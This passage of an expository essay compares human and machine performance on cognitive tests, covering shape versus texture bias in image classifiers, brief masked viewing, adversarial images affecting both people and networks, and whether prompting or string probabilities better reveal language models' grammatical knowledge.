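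Part of Ullman and colleagues' finding still holds. People and machines need different patches, so they evidently rely on different details. Firestone considers this less important than a difference in the process of recognition, much as a child's preference for stickers over money matters less than how she learns from rewards. That is reasonable if the question is whether recognition breaks down suddenly, but the details matter a great deal for predicting whether a machine will recognise the same half-hidden objects as a person.

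Tailoring a task also lets the tester keep changing it until the machine succeeds. Funke and colleagues avoided this by using nearly the same search procedure as the original study and changing who did the recognising. Their measure differed only in being stricter. They compared the last recognisable patch with the best of the unrecognisable ones, while Ullman and colleagues had used the worst.

### When accommodation becomes teaching

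Firestone extends the idea of a suitable task to a machine's training, where the idea is harder to defend. His example is a set of experiments on *convolutional neural networks* (CNNs), image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole picture.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Ten people and four networks sorted them into 16 categories. The instructions told people that there was no right or wrong answer. The researchers then took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the share that went by shape:

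shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

The figure was 96% for people and 22% for ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network. None of the other three networks reached 50%.

One likely reason is that texture was enough to do well in training. Geirhos and colleagues report that a network limited to windows of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show the outline of a cat, put the right label among its top five for 70% of ImageNet photographs. So they made a new version of ImageNet by redrawing each photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless as clues. On these pictures, the network with the small windows reached only 10%. Training ResNet-50 on them raised its shape bias from 22% to 81%.

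A network can also learn to rely more on shape without training on paintings. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs with random changes of colour, blur and noise. They also cropped the photographs less severely, because the usual method can cut an image down to 8% of its area and lose the outline of the object. Together with longer training, these changes raised shape bias from 19.5% to 62% but lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 77% to 71%.

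Firestone concludes that the networks could always have classified by shape, but did not until their environment required it. But the experiments show only that this type of network can *learn* to classify by shape. Because training changed the network's internal settings, they do not show that the network that called the cat an elephant already had the ability.

Firestone attributes an English speaker's failure to understand Mandarin to a lack of knowledge. If she took a long course and then understood it, nobody would say the course had revealed knowledge she already had. Retraining ResNet-50 was like taking the course. Geirhos and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and trained it on the whole collection of redrawn pictures 60 times, correcting its answers throughout.

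A high score after training can also conceal how little a network has learned. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones, and it got 99.95% right on new images of the same kind, while people scored 88%. But when the researchers changed the thickness or colour of the lines, the network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while people did just as well with white lines as with black ones. The network trained on painted pictures had learned something broader, since it also coped better with most kinds of image distortion that were absent from its training. This makes its new ability more impressive but does not show that it had the ability before that training.

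Evidence about the original network has to come from tests that leave it unchanged. In one such test, Hermann and colleagues extracted more information about shape from the later layers of ImageNet-trained networks than the networks' answers reflected. Like a positive probe result, this is weak evidence of competence on its own.

Testing the network on shape and texture separately gives better evidence. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, criticise pictures that combine conflicting shapes and textures because one feature often obscures the other. In a picture that combines a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, for example, the keyboard is unrecognisable. They also object to measuring bias as a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right, though the second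 is far better at both.

Their own test uses some images that show only shape and others that show only texture. People can easily identify the objects from that feature alone, such as an hourglass from its shape or brain coral from its texture. A network scores 1 if it ranks the right label first, 1/2 if it ranks it second, and 1/100 if it ranks it hundredth. An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 did about equally well with both features. Texture accounted for 0.49 of its combined score, compared with 0.77 on the conflicting pictures.

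These figures don't contradict Geirhos and colleagues' result as directly as Kim and colleagues suggest. The older test shows which feature a network follows when the two disagree, and the newer one shows how well it can use each alone. A network could use each feature well on its own and still follow texture when the two conflict.

The results suggest that the original ResNet-50 could recognise some objects by shape, at least those with distinctive outlines. Retraining changed which feature it relied on and probably also improved its use of shape. Firestone was partly right about the hidden ability, but the retraining he cited does not demonstrate it.

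### What newer vision models do

Most of these experiments used CNNs trained on ImageNet, so their scores describe machine vision from roughly 2012 to 2020. Kim and colleagues also tested two newer types of models: OpenCLIP, which learns from images paired with text, and DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. Both favoured shape in the new test. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in image classifiers trained with language guidance. Many current models also answer in free text, so they no longer have to choose from a fixed list of labels.

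A preference for shape does not mean a network processes whole objects as people do. *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks* found that networks trained on sketches, which contain little texture, learned how neighbouring features fit together. But the features they needed covered at most about 4–5% of the image.

### Choosing a remedy

| Constraint | Example | Remedy | Precaution |
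|---|---|---|---|
| The machine receives detail that people cannot | Pixel changes too small for a screen or the eye | Limit the machine: filter its input through a model of the eye | Do not treat the limited machine's score as its best |
| The machine has extra information or speed | A game program that always sees the whole map | Limit the machine: hide part of the map and slow its reactions | Check that the missing information is not part of the ability |
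| The machine has a fixed set of answers | A classifier's list of labels | Limit people: make them choose from the same list | Include tempting alternatives, and report average agreement and the chance rate |
| One side's responses determined the test material | Image patches chosen at the point where people fail | Suit the task to each side: select material for each in the same way | Fix the selection procedure before seeing the scores |
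| The two sides need different rewards or ways to respond | Water for rats, money for adults | Suit the task to each side | Check that both versions still test the same ability |
| The machine's training never required the ability | Photographs that a network can classify by texture | Test the unchanged machine with simpler material | Report a retrained machine as a different system |

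## Testing people with a single brief glance

The image classifiers in most of these comparisons are feedforward networks, in which information passes once from input to output, with no loops. Human vision has loops almost everywhere. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the brain's object-recognition pathway runs alongside one or more connections of other kinds. A person looking at a photograph for a few seconds can also move her eyes and check anything that seems odd. If she does better than the network, she may know more about objects, or she may only have been able to look again.

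Researchers can easily limit a person to one look at a picture, whereas giving a trained network a second look is hard. They show the picture for a fraction of a second and then cover it with a meaningless pattern called a *mask*. Firestone suggests using brief presentation, along with forced labels, to impose a machine's limits on people.

### What the mask does

Signals from the eye pass through a series of brain areas, and later areas send feedback to earlier ones. Researchers call the first pass the *feedforward sweep*. VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, reports that people can tell whether a new scene contains an animal in less than 150 milliseconds. Crouzet, Joubert and colleagues (2012), in *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, put the earliest button presses later, at 250–270 milliseconds.

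The mask starts its own sweep slightly after the picture's, so it does not catch up, but it disturbs the earlier areas while feedback is still returning to them. VanRullen notes that when a mask appeared about 30 ms after the scene, people's fastest correct responses were almost the same as without one. Recordings from the visual cortex fit this account, because a mask leaves the early part of a cell's response nearly unchanged and interrupts the later part.

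Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, used a typical procedure:

| Step | Setting | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| A cross in the middle of the screen | 500–1,000 ms | Where the person is looking, and so which part of the picture is sharp |
| The picture | 63 or 71 ms | How much she can take in, since she has no time to look at another part |
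| The mask | Ten random high-contrast patterns, 20 ms each | How long her visual system can keep working on the picture |
| The answer | One of two buttons, within 2,200 or 2,500 ms of the mask | The length of the trial |

A two-second deadline does little to limit thinking, because people have plenty of time to reconsider what they saw. A much shorter deadline would leave less time for feedback, although *Ultrafast Image Categorization in Biology and Neural Models* notes that context and expectation can influence even very fast answers.

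### Detecting animals in 20 milliseconds

*A feedforward architecture accounts for rapid categorization* (Serre, Oliva and Poggio, 2007) tested whether a feedforward model could match people under these conditions. The model alternates two kinds of unit. One kind responds most strongly to a particular pattern, such as a bar at a certain angle. The other takes the strongest response from several units that detect the same pattern at slightly different positions and sizes, so it keeps responding if the bar moves a little. Later layers combine bars into corners and more complex shapes.

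The researchers used 1,200 greyscale photographs, half of them containing an animal. They trained the model's final stage on half of the photographs and tested it on the rest, repeating this 20 times with a different split each time. Twenty-four people saw each photograph for 20 ms, then a blank screen for 30 ms and a mask for 80 ms. They answered correctly about 80% of the time, and the model was correct 82% of the time.

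Two systems can reach the same score by missing different pictures, so Serre and colleagues also compared the answers picture by picture. The correlation between how often people and the model answered "animal" was 0.84 when an animal's body filled the picture and 0.60 when the animal was far away. People and the model also performed similarly on photographs turned sideways or upside down, although the model had been trained only on upright ones. This agreement is better evidence of similar processing than the matching scores are, but it is far from complete. For example, the model labelled one picture "animal" on every run, while only a quarter of the people did.

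Another 21 people saw the mask at different delays. They did better as the delay grew, and beat the model when the mask came more than 80 ms after the picture appeared or when there was no mask. But people who saw the mask after 50 ms scored only about five percentage points lower than people who saw no mask, so extra time added little in this task. Serre and colleagues leave open whether feedback explains the improvement.

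### Pictures that take the brain longer

An experiment showed that feedback matters more for some pictures than for others. Researchers tested two macaques and 88 people on 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object. Each picture appeared for 100 ms, and the viewer then chose between two objects. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 of the pictures and about as well as AlexNet on 149.

They then recorded activity at 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the object-recognition pathway. They trained a simple classifier to identify the object from each 10 ms of activity. The classifier typically matched the monkeys' accuracy 115 ms after a picture appeared if AlexNet could also recognise it, and after 145 ms if AlexNet did poorly on it. The cells began responding equally early to both sets of pictures, so a later first response does not explain the delay.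 AlexNet-like networks predicted the cells' early activity much better than their activity after 150 ms.

Kar and DiCarlo (2021), in *Fast Recurrent Processing via Ventrolateral Prefrontal Cortex*, call pictures that take longer to process "late-solved". They used a drug to switch off part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex and concluded that the visual system needs fast signals through this area to recognise objects reliably.

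These results complicate the comparison between a glance and a feedforward network. The delay was only about 30 ms, so feedback still has time to help when a picture is shown briefly without a mask. Even a mask may not block all feedback, since *Early recurrent feedback facilitates visual object recognition under challenging conditions* reports that feedback from one brain area to the area just below it can act within 10 ms. Partly hidden objects are a particular concern, because *Beyond core object recognition* lists them among the cases that seem to need more than a single feedforward sweep.

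The number of layers in the network matters too. Very deep feedforward networks and shallower networks with loops both predicted the monkeys' late activity better than AlexNet did. Extra layers may therefore perform some of the same computation as loops in the brain. If so, people limited to a single glance are a poor match for a very deep network.

### Adversarial images at a glance

Elsayed and colleagues gave people a brief glance at images to test whether changes that make a network mistake a cat for a dog also affect people. Researchers normally design an adversarial image to fool one network whose settings they know. Elsayed and colleagues could not read the settings of a human brain, so they looked for changes that would fool many different networks, hoping these would also work on people.

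They used ten networks and put a model of the retina in front of each. This layer blurred the picture more towards its edges, as an eye fixed on the centre would. The researchers based the amount of blur on measurements of macaque vision and on the size and distance of the screen.

A program then adjusted the picture in small steps. At each step it worked out how to change every pixel so that the networks would give "dog" a higher probability. It combined their probabilities with this rule:

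combined probability of "dog" ∝ e^(average of log P(dog) over the ten networks)

The rule uses the symbol ∝, meaning "proportional to", because the program then rescales the results for "dog" and "not dog" so that they add up to 1. The rule gives a lot of weight to a network that strongly disagrees. If two networks gave "dog" a probability of 90% and a third gave it 0.1%, the combined figure would be about 30%, compared with 60% for a plain average. The program therefore had to find changes that worked on all the networks. It could alter each pixel by up to 32 levels on a scale from 0 to 255, which is enough for people to notice.

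The 38 participants sorted pictures into cats and dogs, spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage. The experiment had four conditions, shown here for cats and dogs:

| Condition | Picture | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | A cat | To measure ordinary errors at this speed |
| Adversarial | A cat, altered so that networks label it "dog" | To see whether people make more errors |
| Flipped | A cat, with the same pattern of changes turned upside down | To check whether any similar pattern would cause as many errors |
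| False choice | An aeroplane, altered towards "dog" | To see whether the changes favour "dog" when both answers are wrong |

In the false-choice condition, people picked the targeted answer more than half the time for all three pairs. This shows that the changes did more than spoil the picture, because a spoiled picture of an aeroplane should look no more like a dog than like a cat. The effect was clear in quicker answers but not in slower ones.

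People also made more errors on adversarial pictures than on flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the same data again and estimate the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The adversarial pictures had a far larger effect on two networks that the researchers had not used to make them, lowering the networks' accuracy by 72 to 89 points compared with the flipped pictures.

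Firestone presents this experiment as a successful use of a retina layer to make the machine see more as a human eye does. But the participants saw no pictures made without the layer, so their answers cannot show whether it mattered. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that it did after removing it for a single picture of a cat, but the cat already looked rather like a dog, and the picture was not part of the experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues later found that the layer was "not essential" and could not detect a reliably strong benefit from it. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivity to these changes, but weak evidence that this had gone unnoticed because eyes differ from image files.

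### When people can look for as long as they like

Most of the altered pictures did not fool people who had plenty of time. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback may protect people from adversarial images. They also consider that people may still be vulnerable, but that changes designed on feedforward networks stop working once feedback begins.

Veerabadran and colleagues tested people without a time limit. Someone who can study an altered photograph of a cat will still call it a cat, so they asked participants to compare images instead of naming them. A participant might see two copies of a photograph of an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and have to say which looked more like a cat. In other trials, participants had to say which looked more like a truck. A general preference for the sharper or less distorted copy would produce the same choice both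 times, so it could not explain answers that changed with the question.

Even when no pixel had changed by more than two levels out of 255, people tended to choose the copy that the networks favoured. They did so only 52% of the time, compared with 85.3% for a network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. The researchers could detect such a small effect only because nearly 400 people made many choices each.

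Another of their experiments raises doubts about how much the brief exposure contributed to the original result. When 50 people sorted the altered cats and dogs without a time limit, they made errors on 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the flipped ones. This 4.6-point difference is within the range that Veerabadran and colleagues estimate for brief exposures. The comparison is rough because the participants were different and saw only cats and dogs. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that the larger changes may simply have hidden useful parts of the picture, which could also explain some errors in the original experiment.

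They also compared pictures made with convolutional networks and with *self-attention* networks, in which every patch of a picture can directly influence every other patch. The visual system does not work this way, yet people who had to choose between the two kinds of picture more often said that the self-attention ones looked like the target. A network can therefore predict some human responses without resembling the brain's wiring.

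Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, found a much larger effect. They used networks made harder to fool by training on adversarial images. Image changes that still fooled these networks also fooled people, who saw each picture for 200 ms without a mask and chose from nine kinds of animal. With the largest changes in the main comparison, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original picture. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed on an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. Varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 ms made little difference.

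Gaziv and colleagues call these changes small, and their measure needs some explanation:

size of change = √(sum of the squared changes to all 150,528 colour values)

Each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The changes moved an image by a distance of up to 30, while two ordinary ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of 30 would shift every value by about 0.077, or roughly 20 levels out of 255, which is ten times the smallest change Veerabadran and colleagues used.

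Whether these people made errors is also debatable. If a program adds scales and a fin to a photograph of a dog, "fish" may be a reasonable answer. Elsayed and colleagues foresaw this problem and wrote that studies giving people unlimited time would need a better standard of truth than human labels. Either way, Gaziv and colleagues' result shows that some networks respond to features that also strongly affect people, and that people can resist changes designed on an ordinary network without resisting all changes of the same size.

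### Mixing up objects

Hurried people make another kind of error that also appears in *vision-language models*, which take both pictures and text as input. To tell a red square and a blue circle from a blue square and a red circle, a viewer must keep track of which colour goes with which shape. Psychologists call this the *binding problem*. Campbell and colleagues' *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) links the models' failures at tasks such as counting and visual search to this problem, and compares them with the errors people make when they have no time to examine objects one by one.

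In a typical search task, the viewer has to say whether a picture contains a green T among green Ls and red Ts. The picture contains green letters and Ts even when it has no green T. A system with a separate code for each combination of colour and letter could not mix them up, but it would need 260 codes for ten colours and 26 letters. Coding colours and letters separately takes only 36 codes, but the system can then pair the wrong colour and letter when several objects are present.

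*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) examined this task in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, and traced its errors to interference between objects with overlapping codes. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) found that vision-language models use an object's position as a kind of index to keep its features together, and that binding errors occur when this mechanism fails. The two explanations may be compatible, since interference between similar objects could make the index fail.

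These findings suggest that a model can fail a search task even though it can recognise both green things and Ts. Binding is an auxiliary demand in a test of letter recognition, but it is the ability being tested when a model has to describe a scene with many objects. The evidence about mechanisms also needs checking in the larger models of 2026, which may handle more objects before making such errors.

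The comparison with hurried people also has a practical limit, because a mask takes the picture away from a person, but a vision-language model can keep using the picture while it writes. Researchers could compare people who see a brief, masked picture with a model that must give an immediate one-word answer. Separately, they could let people look for as long as they like and have the model list the objects and their positions before answering.

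### Choosing exposure times

Testing people at a single exposure time reveals little about why they and a network differ. A better design shows the same pictures at several durations, with and without a mask, and uses different people for each condition so that nobody sees a picture twice. Each condition should include some clean, easy pictures to check that people could see well enough to do the task.

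The important comparison is between people's errors and the network's errors on each picture. If shorter exposures make people fail on the same pictures as the network and give the same wrong answers, extra processing time probably explains part of the usual difference. If people make more errors but on different pictures, the brief glance has made the task harder without making people more like the network. If people still do much better than the network after a masked glance, their advantage does not depend on a long look, though it may still depend on very fast feedback.

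Testing people with a brief glance can explain why they do better than a network, but it doesn't show that the network has a hidden ability. Suppose people recognise a half-hidden chair when they see it for a full second, but fail as the network does when they see it for 50 ms. Time for further processing would then be a plausible reason for the human advantage, but the network might still fail even if it had loops for further processing.

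## Measuring a language model's knowledge by prompt or by probability

Participants in the experiments on brief glances had to give an answer because researchers cannot directly observe what a person has seen. With a language model, researchers can either ask questions or read the probabilities it assigns to text without asking it anything.

Researchers can use two methods to test whether a language model knows a rule of grammar. A *metalinguistic prompt* asks the model to judge or report on language, for example by saying whether a sentence is correct. *Direct probability measurement* compares the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences of a minimal pair.

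### One model, two results

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model has learned that a verb agrees with its subject. She uses this minimal pair:

- The letters from my aunt were late.
- The letters from my aunt was late.

The probability of a whole sentence is very small, so researchers usually work with its natural logarithm, which is negative and closer to zero for more probable sentences. If a model's log probability is −18.2 for the grammatical sentence and −21.5 for the ungrammatical one, the difference is 3.3, so the model gives the grammatical sentence about 27 times (e^3.3) the probability of the other. Word frequency cannot explain this preference, because the grammatical sentence contains "were", which is less common than "was".

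The tester then asks the same model which sentence is better English, 1 or 2, and tries both orders. These figures are invented too:

| Order | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Answer | Log ratio in favour of the grammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical sentence first | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1 (right) | ln(0.80 ÷ 0.20) = 1.39 |
| Grammatical sentence second | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 (wrong) | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.70) = −0.85 |

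The model tends to answer "1" whichever sentence comes first, so the order a tester tried would determine whether they concluded that it knows the rule. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) cancels this bias by averaging the log ratios from the two orders. Here the average is 0.27, a preference of only about 1.3 to 1.

### How well the two methods agree

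Hu and Levy compared the methods in six models. Three were versions of Flan-T5 with 80 million to 3 billion *parameters*, the numerical settings that training adjusts. The other three were OpenAI models from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 series.

| Task | Material | What the prompt asked |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the last word | 384 simple factual sentences and 222 news items | Which word is most likely to come next |
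| Choose between two words | 395 pairs, such as "The archer released the arrow/interview" | Which of the two words is more likely |
| Judge one sentence | 735 minimal pairs | Whether the sentence is good English |
| Compare two sentences | The same 735 pairs | Which sentence is better English |

Each prompt had three wordings. Measuring probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results, with a few exceptions in the two word-level tasks. Prompted answers were more accurate when the model saw both sentences than when it judged one at a time. The further a task was from predicting the next word, the less the prompted answers agreed with the probabilities.

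The word-prediction task offers the clearest comparison, because a model's probability for the next word is its prediction. If the model gives a different prediction when asked, it has failed to report its own prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that failing a metalinguistic prompt does not prove that a model has failed to learn a rule. They gave the models no worked examples, and such examples might have brought the results of the two methods closer together.

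### The dispute over grammaticality judgements

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, reached a much harsher verdict by asking models directly. They used 80 English sentences, half of them ungrammatical, covering eight constructions, including centre-embedding and the order of adjectives. They asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" ten times for each sentence, for 2,400 answers in total.

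| Model | Accuracy | Share of "yes" answers | "Yes" to grammatical sentences | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns can be calculated from the other two, because half of the sentences were grammatical. All three models answered "yes" 11 to 18 percentage points more often to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, so they were at least somewhat sensitive to the difference. But none did better than chance on the ungrammatical sentences.

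The models' answers to the same sentence also varied. On average, a model gave its less frequent answer 1.84 times out of ten, where five would be the maximum. This instability does not explain the low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues kept only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of "yes" rose to 85%.

Eighty native speakers judged the same sentences, also ten times each. They were about as accurate as the models on grammatical sentences and much more accurate on ungrammatical ones. The speakers' answers became more accurate and more stable with repetition, while the models' answers showed no general improvement.

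Dentella and colleagues expected critics to say that the models had not understood the question. They replied that the models had issued no error messages, but this is weak evidence because a model that misreads a question will usually answer it anyway. Their stronger reply was that if critics can always reject a test as unsuitable for models, even when it suits people, no result could count against the claim that models have humanlike language. Critics can avoid this problem by proposing a different test that the models could also fail.

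#### The reanalysis

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, proposed such a test. They paired each of the 80 sentences with another that used the same words as far as possible and differed only in the grammatical feature in question, then compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two sentences. The models now scored at or near 100% on every construction except centre-embedding, on which people had judged only 47.1% of the sentences correctly.

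The probabilities also helped predict which sentences people would accept. The higher the probability a model assigned to a sentence relative to its partner, the more people had called it grammatical, with correlations of 0.74 and 0.67 in magnitude for the two davinci models.

Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which were marked as ungrammatical in the key. Some participants also accepted "themselves" to refer to one person, as many English speakers do. These answers follow such a regular pattern that they are hard to call slips.

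Finally, they noticed that people had pressed one of two keys, while the models had answered freely. They gave four models the wording people had seen, including the instruction to respond with C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Both davinci models were still near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 were more accurate than people, even by the original answer key.

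#### The reply

In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that the reanalysis had replaced a judgement of one sentence with a choice between two. People can say that a sentence is wrong without seeing a corrected version. More than half of the sentences in the reanalysis were also new. They argued that if probability shows whether a sentence is grammatical, a cut-off should separate good sentences from bad ones. They found that the best possible cut-off classified only 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, almost the same accuracy as when the models had answered questions.

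They also criticised how Hu and colleagues had scored the prompted answers. One model had answered "I will be meeting with John and Karen C" instead of just "C", and the reanalysis counted this as correct. Their reply gives only this example and no count of similar cases, so it does not show how much the scoring affected the result.

Leivada and colleagues are right that the pair test measures less than the task people did, because a model that recognises the better of two sentences might not be able to reject the worse one when shown it alone. But the reanalysis shows that the davinci models' near-chance answers were poor evidence that they had not learned the rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 also succeeded when asked for judgements, which was the method the original team had wanted. Neither side asked people to choose between the two sentences of a pair, which would have made the comparison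 with probabilities much more direct.

### Why no single cut-off works

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, answer the argument about the cut-off with a simple theory of where sentences come from. A writer has a message to express and usually expresses it grammatically, but sometimes makes an error. If errors are rare, and an ungrammatical sentence is usually a failed attempt at the nearest grammatical one, then approximately:

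log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical version) = log P(message) + log P(error)

The two sentences in a minimal pair convey the same message, so subtracting one log probability from the other removes the effect of the message and leaves only the effect of the grammatical error. Without a pair, the message can easily affect a sentence's probability more than the error does.

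They illustrate how a sentence's message affects its probability with "Cordelia went to the store herself" and "He went to the store herself". People write about an unnamed "he" far more often than about someone called Cordelia. If the log probability of the message is −26 for Cordelia and −15 for "he", and the error subtracts 5, the grammatical sentence scores −26 and the ungrammatical one −20. A cut-off at −22 would then reject the grammatical sentence and accept the ungrammatical one, even though the error greatly lowers the sentence's probability.

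They tested the theory on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As predicted, the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together. When they mixed the English sentences without regard to pairs, a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time. Within matched pairs, the grammatical sentence scored higher about 80% of the time. The advantage for pairs is fairly small, although the 75% figure came from scores that had already been corrected for length.

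Such corrections matter because every extra word lowers a sentence's probability, and a rare word lowers it more than a common one. The best-known correction is the *syntactic log-odds ratio*, or SLOR:

SLOR = (log P from the model − log P from word frequencies alone) ÷ number of words

Suppose a six-word sentence with common words has a log probability of −20, and another with rare words has a log probability of −32. If word frequencies alone would give −38 and −50, both sentences have a SLOR of 3, so the rare words no longer count against the second sentence. SLOR does not correct for the effect of an unlikely message.

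A sentence can also be odd without breaking any rule of grammar, like "The archer released the interview". In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) measured how different kinds of oddity affected the probabilities that eight models assigned to sentences. The models assigned even lower probabilities to sentences with odd meanings than to ungrammatical ones. The researchers concluded that probability differences alone cannot reveal what a model knows about syntax.

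The finding fits the theory, because an odd meaning is an unlikely message. It shows how much the test depends on the person who builds the pairs, not that the models lack the rules. That person must already know which sentence is ungrammatical and must keep the meaning constant. A preference within a good pair shows that the model is sensitive to the error, but not that it treats grammatical errors as a separate category from strange ideas. Researchers have begun to look for such a category by probing models' internal states, as in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026).

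### The demand gap in smaller models

The davinci models did well when measured by probability but badly when prompted, while GPT-4 did well when prompted. This suggests that metalinguistic prompts underestimate the knowledge of weaker models more, much as a demanding search test underestimated Anna's ability more than Clara's. Hu and Frank tested this idea on 13 base models, which had only learned to continue text, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models were all open, so anyone can download them and read their probabilities.

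| Ability | Task | High-demand test | Low-demand test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Complete a grid of numbers | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the listed answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Solve a problem with a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the right and tempting answers |
| Word prediction | Supply the last word of a passage | Measure the word's probability after a question asking for it | Measure its probability straight after the passage |
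| Grammar | Find the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair | Ask which sentence is more correct, in both orders | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

A typical grid in the analogy task looks like this:

- 593, 892, 197
- 847, 143, 542
- 122, 527, ?

The middle digit stays the same within each row. The first digits are always 5, 8 and 1 in some order, and the last digits are always 3, 2 and 7, so the missing number is 823.

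Hu and Frank use *production* for writing an answer and *forced choice* for picking one from a list. A language model can fail at production even though, unlike a person, it has no speech to control. Suppose it assigns a probability of 20% to the right answer, 5% to each wrong answer on the list, and 25% to a wrong answer that isn't on the list. It will pass the forced-choice test but most likely write a wrong answer, even though its probabilities are the same in both tests.

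Forced choice is not always easier than production. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at production, possibly because the wrong options were written to be hard to reject.

#### Calculating the gap

Hu and Frank measure the demand gap as a difference in *log odds*, the logarithm of the odds of answering correctly:

log odds = ln(accuracy ÷ (1 − accuracy))

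demand gap = log odds on the low-demand test − log odds on the high-demand test

| Invented model | Low-demand accuracy | High-demand accuracy | Log odds | Demand gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 80% | 55% | 1.386 and 0.201 | 1.19 |
| Large | 90% | 85% | 2.197 and 1.735 | 0.46 |

Log odds give more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75, because it halves the number of errors. A plain difference in percentages could make a gap seem to shrink just because a strong model has little room to improve. However, log odds become infinite at 0% or 100%. This happened with the smallest model in the reflective-reasoning task, so Hu and Frank had to leave it off their graph. For word prediction, which has no accuracy score, they used the difference in the log probability of the right word.

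#### What happened as the models grew

Models generally did better on low-demand tests, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. For each ability, Hu and Frank ran an *interaction test* to check whether the difference between the two methods changed with model size. The effect was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), word prediction (p = 0.005) and, narrowly, grammar (p = 0.046), but not for reflective reasoning.

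Reflective reasoning is an exception because larger models did not simply get better at it. They gave the tempting answer a much higher probability than the right one, such as $3 for a coat when the right answer was $1.50. Small models gave the right answer a slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave other, stranger answers a higher probability than either. A forced choice between $1.50 and $3 therefore made the small models look more reflective than they were.

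Some model families also did not show the pattern. On several tasks, the gap differed little between Pythia models of different sizes, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as most of the other families. On the grammar prompt, Pythia and OLMo models of every size scored close to chance.

Guessing complicates the two comparisons between production and forced choice. A model that cannot solve the grid will almost never write 823 but will sometimes pick it from a list, so it will show a demand gap without any hidden ability. The grammar task avoids this problem because guessing gives 50% by either method, but the effect of model size there was only narrowly significant. Word prediction provides the clearest support.

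Hu and Frank also followed one model, OLMo 7B, through ten stages of its training. They tested only analogical reasoning and word prediction, because even the finished model did poorly on the high-demand tests of the other two abilities. In both tasks, the model did well on the low-demand test earlier in training than on the high-demand one. For word prediction, the directly measured probabilities soon levelled off at a high value, while the prompted ones kept improving. A researcher who used only prompts would have concluded that the ability developed later than it did, as Piaget may have done with object permanence.

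### Whether the gap persists in large models

In large open models, prompting can give higher accuracy than probability. Song and colleagues tested 21 models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,048 minimal pairs, using eight prompts. Prompting gave higher accuracy than probability for models with at least 70 billion parameters and lower accuracy for smaller ones.

The two methods also differed on which pairs a model got right. Song and colleagues found Cohen's kappa values of around 0.25, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

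One study tested whether a model's answers report its own probabilities. If they do, the answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model, such as one trained in the same way from a different random starting point. The answers contained information about grammar, but they did not match the model's own probabilities any better, so the study found no sign that the model had special access to them.

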